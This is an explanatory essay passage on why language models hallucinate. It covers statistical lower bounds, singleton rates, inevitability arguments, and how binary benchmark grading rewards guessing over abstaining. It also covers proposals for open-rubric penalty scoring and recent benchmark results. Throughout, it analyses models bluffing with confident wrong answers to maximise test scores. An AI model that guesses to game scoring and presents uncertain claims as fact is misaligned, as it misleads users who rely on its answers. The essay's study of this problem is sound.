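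A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from only the two words before it. It therefore can't use the "She" or "He" at the start of a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If both openings are equally common, its error rate is at least 1/2, however much text it trains on.

Kalai and colleagues list three further causes:

- Some computations are too hard. If an encryption scheme is secure, no efficient program can decrypt a message without the key, so any specific answer is a guess.
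- Some prompts are unlike the training text. A model that has rarely seen the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may give the wrong answer.
- Real training text contains falsehoods, and base models repeat them.

The bounds leave out false training text on purpose, to show that hallucinations would occur without it. Actual error rates may well be higher.

### Tests on small models

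Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which Kalai and Vempala reviewed for publication, tested the 2023 theorem on models small enough that they could fully control the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained each model on 10,000 film facts listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which may be why hallucination didn't climb as fast as the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns were looking for this pattern and didn't strictly check the theorem's inequality.

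They then trained four small language models on made-up biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations.

Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating some of the training examples. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training, the hallucination rate of a model called T5-Small fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly under ordinary training.

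The 40% figure is probably a poor guide to chatbots. In the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, early repetition reduced it by 8–10%, and doing both had no effect. These results are consistent with the theorem, which sets a minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models but doesn't imply that miscalibrated ones will hallucinate less. The link between singletons and hallucination is the more convincing result, though the experiments covered only small models and simple, structured facts.

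### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable "only for base models". A program could avoid it by using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. A base model could also avoid errors by being badly calibrated, so the claim is about base models trained in the normal way.

Vempala made a stronger-sounding claim to Georgia Tech in November 2026, that hallucinations are inevitable, but he may have meant only base models. He explained that until a model has seen every piece of information in the world, it may "have to guess the answer to some questions", though a model that can abstain doesn't have to guess. He also said that researchers need to work out how much of the problem is unavoidable and how much comes from developers' priorities, which fits that reading.

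Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every model hallucinates. They imagine a list of all the models in some class, at every stage of training, and a list of all possible questions. They define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, and do the same for the second question and second model, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. A variation on the argument makes every model wrong infinitely often.

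The proof works, but it has little bearing on birthdays or court cases. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the one correct output as a hallucination, so "I don't know" is normally a hallucination too, and the database program fails by definition. They also construct the correct answers to defeat the models. Infinitely many errors can still be rare in practice if people almost never ask the questions that cause them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), a reply, makes this last point in its title.

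Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that under the same regularity assumption, a model can't escape the 2023 theorem just by giving up calibration. If a model puts any probability on statements outside its training data, it will almost certainly hallucinate some of the time. Suppose unseen statements outnumber facts by 1,000 to 1, and a model puts 10% of its probability on unseen statements. Its expected hallucination rate is at least 9.99%, whether or not it is calibrated. Spreading the 10% widely puts most of it on falsehoods, and concentrating it on one statement almost always means picking a false one.

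So a miscalibrated model avoids falsehoods only if it makes no new claims about arbitrary facts. Both the database program and the model that answers from memory or abstains meet this condition.

### What a model loses by playing safe

Never saying anything new would be a serious limitation. Other theorists have studied how much a model must leave out to avoid errors, using a setting without calibration or probabilities. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), *Language Generation in the Limit*, an adversary picks a "language", meaning any infinite set of valid strings, from a known list of candidates. The adversary reveals the language's strings one at a time, and an algorithm has to produce new ones without being told whether they are valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm will, after a finite number of mistakes, produce only valid new strings, whichever language the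 adversary picks.

The algorithm does this by limiting what it produces. Suppose the language might be all whole numbers or only the even ones, and every example so far is even. Producing only even numbers is safe in both cases but could miss half the language. A single odd example would show that the language is all whole numbers, but when there are infinitely many candidate languages, the algorithm may never identify the right one and may limit its output to ever smaller parts of the language.

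Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most collections of candidate languages, no model in a large class that includes next-token predictors can avoid errors and still eventually cover the whole language. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently found similar limits in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*.

The answer depends on how coverage is measured. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) puts the language's strings in a fixed order and measures, counting from the start, the share that an algorithm produces. By that measure, an algorithm can always be valid and cover essentially everything. By a stricter, local measure, there are some collections of languages for which every valid algorithm leaves arbitrarily large gaps where it produces very little.

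These results are about what happens eventually, so unlike the singleton rate they don't predict how often a particular model will err. Kalavasis and colleagues also found that an algorithm can achieve both validity and full coverage for any countable list of languages if it sees examples of invalid strings, labelled as such. This finding applies more directly to chatbots, because feedback during post-training can supply the labels that pretraining text lacks.

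In science, a model that played safe would miss discoveries. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that the 2023 assumptions leave almost no probability for true statements that are missing from the training data, so a model could hardly ever discover anything. They added a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each has a 50% chance of being true, a model can expect one discovery for every hallucination on the frontier.

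They then trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and counted how many proposals exactly matched results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more discoveries. Repeating examples to suppress hallucination, as Miao and Kearns did, might therefore also suppress some correct new ideas.

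## Why do models keep guessing after further training, and would different scoring stop it?

Unlike a base model, a finished assistant doesn't have to imitate text, so post-training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training only partly succeeds at this, because nearly all the tests developers compete on use binary grading, under which a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. They want tests to deduct points for errors and to state the size of the deduction in the prompt. The mathematics behind this proposal is simple and correct, but there is much less evidence for the claim that tests are what keeps models guessing.

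### Why abstaining never wins

Each question on a binary test has a finite number of plausible answers, at least one of which is correct. Whatever probabilities of being correct the model assigns to these answers, they must add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. Giving that answer earns more than 0 points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so abstaining is never the model's best response.

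Kalai and colleagues point out that this also applies to models that can search the web, since guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search fails. The proof doesn't cover questions whose correct answer is "unknown", such as one in a bias test called BBQ that describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb.

Students bluff in exams for the same reason, but they learn outside school that bluffing can have bad consequences. Kalai and colleagues write that language models are always in "test-taking" mode. The researchers imagine a Model A that signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, and a Model B that is similar but guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B scores higher on a binary test, so a developer who goes by scores will prefer it.

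Two real models come close to this. In a post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last two rows below show the calculated score per 100 questions under binary grading and with 1 point deducted for each error.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
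| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score, binary grading | 22 | 24 |
| Score, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

Under binary grading, o4-mini scores 2 points higher than the newer model, though it made almost three times as many errors. A penalty of only 0.05 points per error would put the newer model ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, both models would score worse than a program that answers "I don't know" to everything, because both were wrong more often than they were right.

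### How common is binary grading?

In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks score a model that declines to answer. Eight came from two public leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The others were SWE-bench, in which models fix real software bugs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten used binary grading.

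Of the ten benchmarks, only WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a 10-point scale, can give partial credit for admitting ignorance. But under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6, so guessing may still earn a higher score. Four of the benchmarks, including WildBench, use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept wrong answers, which slightly increases the reward for bluffing.

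Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the researchers picked the leaderboards themselves. Their choices were sensible, though, since Google and OpenAI both used several of these tests to advertise their models. Humanity's Last Exam also measured calibration, on which most models did very poorly, but its main score was accuracy.

### The threshold rule

The proposed remedy starts from a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

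p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. So a model scores best by answering when its confidence is above the threshold and abstaining when it is below.

For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, and a model that is 70% sure expects −0.2. The September 2025 text misprints this penalty as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for a threshold of 0.9. A threshold of 0 is ordinary binary grading.

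A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and nothing for an error. Answering then earns p points on average, and abstaining earns t.

### Why state the rule, and why change the main tests?

Deducting points for errors is an old idea. India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, does it, the American SAT used to, and so did many earlier hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the scoring rule, making it an open rubric, and that the mainstream benchmarks should adopt this approach.

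If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, the test partly measures whether a model's caution happens to match the examiner's. A hidden penalty of 1 favours a model that answers when it is more than 50% sure, while a penalty of 9 favours one that waits until it is 90% sure, even if both know the same facts and judge their confidence equally well. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust how sure it must be before answering and do best at every threshold.

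Stating the scoring rule also makes a test fair even if its threshold is arbitrary, so test designers don't have to find the "right" penalty, which depends on what the answer is for. According to Horokh and Rizzo's account of his March 2026 lecture, Kalai said a mistake about an elevator's capacity is worse than a mistake about an obscure acronym. A wrong birthday is usually harmless, but it could be dangerous if a hospital needs the date to confirm a patient's treatment.

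Kalai and colleagues call the ability to follow any stated confidence threshold "behavioral calibration". The model should abstain when its chance of being right is below the threshold (their own sentence reverses this). An auditor can test for this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. The model doesn't have to state a probability, which avoids replies such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

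The reason to change the main benchmarks, rather than just add a hallucination test, is that abstaining more often lowers a model's score on every binary benchmark. A developer whose model does well on one hallucination test would therefore do worse on many others. Kalai and colleagues contrast this with chatbots' habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which one new test could fix because dropping the word doesn't lower other scores. Software tests such as SWE-bench could also state a confidence threshold, so that a model that doubted its own patch could say so without being penalized.

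### An experiment with open rubrics

Kalai's lecture included a test of this argument. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered SimpleQA questions twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed. The program returned the first answer if they did and "I don't know" if they didn't.

With the scoring hidden, this check made all four models abstain more and hallucinate less, but they also got fewer questions right. For example, suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time, and its wrong answers are all different. Two answers agree only if both are right, which happens 49% of the time. Accuracy falls from 70% to 49%, while errors fall from 30% to zero. Under binary grading, the score drops by 0.21 points per question, but with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, it rises from 0.40 to 0.49.

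When the question stated that abstaining would earn partial credit, all four models abstained more. Horokh and Rizzo report that the agreement check then raised the models' scores, though it had lowered them when the scoring was hidden. As the theory predicts, a developer using such a technique would therefore benefit only on tests that state how they are scored.

The models changed their behaviour because of a sentence in the prompt, with no new training, so they must already have had some usable information about which answers were unreliable. But the experiment covered short factual questions, where it is easy to tell whether two answers agree. A biography can contain thirty claims, some right and some wrong, so a single "I don't know" doesn't suit it well.

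### Do the tests really cause the guessing?

None of this measures how much leaderboards contribute to hallucination. The proof shows which strategy earns the most points, and the survey shows that existing evaluations award points this way, but neither shows that developers train or select their models to earn those points. Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but motivate developers to build models that guess.

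OpenAI's own example also suggests that the incentive to guess isn't overwhelming. The company released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on more than half of SimpleQA, when binary leaderboards were as dominant as ever.

There is better evidence that changing the reward during training can improve calibration. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) had models give a confidence q with each answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q equals p. A model that guesses a birthday at random and gives 90% confidence loses about 0.8 points on average, while one that gives a confidence near zero loses almost nothing. Training with this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while training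 with only the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse.

This supports the idea that binary rewards teach overconfidence, but it doesn't show how far public leaderboards determine which rewards a company uses. A direct test would require a developer to train the same model twice, once to do well on binary benchmarks and once to do well on open-rubric versions of them, and then compare the two in ordinary use.

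### Could models and users cope with it?

The threshold rule only works well if a model can tell how likely it is to be right. Suppose a model is 90% sure of each answer in a set, but only 60% of them are correct. At a threshold of 0.75 it will answer, and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Kalai and colleagues don't claim that current models can follow thresholds accurately, but they argue that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori. The scoring also penalizes overconfidence, which gives developers a reason to reduce it. The agreement check can help too, but it won't catch a mistake that a model makes every time.

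Wei Xing argued in *The Conversation* in 2025 that abstaining could be bad for business because users may dislike a chatbot that often says it doesn't know. Setting a low confidence threshold for casual questions and a high one for medical questions meets part of this objection. A model that is unsure of Kalai's exact birthday could also say that he was born in the autumn, ask a question, or leave out the doubtful detail. But if people do prefer confident guesses, a new scoring rule for leaderboards can't remove companies' reason to supply them.

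An open rubric may test obedience more than honesty, which seems the hardest objection to answer. People don't normally end a question with a table of penalties, and a model could learn to be careful when it sees one but keep guessing when it doesn't. In the lecture experiment, abstention rose once the rubric appeared, which shows that behaviour can depend on the instruction. Kalai and colleagues can fairly reply that a hidden rule has no single best response, and that a company could put a threshold in the standing instructions its chatbot receives before every conversation. That would make the skill useful in practice, but testers would still need to measure separately how a model behaves when nobody has set a threshold.

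### Tests that now penalise errors

Some testers have moved toward the scoring the 2025 paper recommended. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) cite it in *AA-Omniscience* as a reason for the benchmark they built at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The benchmark has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.

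Of the 36 models they tested at launch, only three scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their wrong answers greatly lowered their scores. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that a later version could lower the penalty for errors to 0.5. That would fix the ranking but reward more guessing, because answering would raise a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeded one-third. Publishing accuracy beside the index, as Jackson and colleagues already do, seems a better safeguard against models too cautious to be useful.

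The benchmark is only partly an open rubric, because its prompt includes the rule that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer but omits the size of the penalty for a wrong answer.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses a net score with a penalty of 1. Kalai pointed out in his lecture that such a score still rewards guessing whenever a model is more than 50% sure, which is far too low a bar for some uses. But the score does show things that accuracy would hide. Anthropic reports that, on factual questions answered without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones. Binary grading would count that as an improvement, but Mythos 5.1's net score is slightly lower.

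Mainstream tests have changed less consistently. Artificial Analysis now also runs a legal benchmark that gives no credit to a document containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. But its coding benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, scores only whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change. Vempala told Georgia Tech in November 2026 that tests encouraging guesses were still an "industry-wide" problem.

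### How often do models guess now?

The best models of late 2026 answer far more questions correctly than those of 2025, but some still guess readily instead of declining to answer. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and about 31% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 later got 67% right with an index of 43, according to Artificial Analysis, which implies that about 24% were wrong. The older model gave wrong answers to about half of the questions it didn't get right, and the newer one to nearly three-quarters. The remaining questions may be more likely to produce wrong answers, so this doesn't prove that the newer model is more prone to guessing, but most of its higher score clearly comes from greater knowledge rather than from declining to answer when unsure.

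In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the following results, from which the shares of wrong answers, and Gemini's share of right ones, can be worked out approximately:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Index (penalty of 1) | 46 | 54 |

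Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the board, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index. Which model looks best therefore still depends on the scoring rule, as it did with OpenAI's two small models. At a threshold of 0.9, where each error loses 9 points, the same answers would give Gemini a score above zero and Fable about −130. That comparison is a little unfair to Fable, which might have abstained more if the prompt had stated such a penalty.

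Published "hallucination rates" are hard to compare because testers define them differently. Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by all the answers that weren't right, which gives 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon even though only about 5% of its answers were wrong. OpenAI reports rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the company had changed the published figures to 2% and 9.4%, then changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told her that OpenAI's technical report on the model hardly describes the test and doesn't give the number of questions. The drop from Sol to Astra is encouraging, but a low error rate is hard to interpret without the abstention rate.
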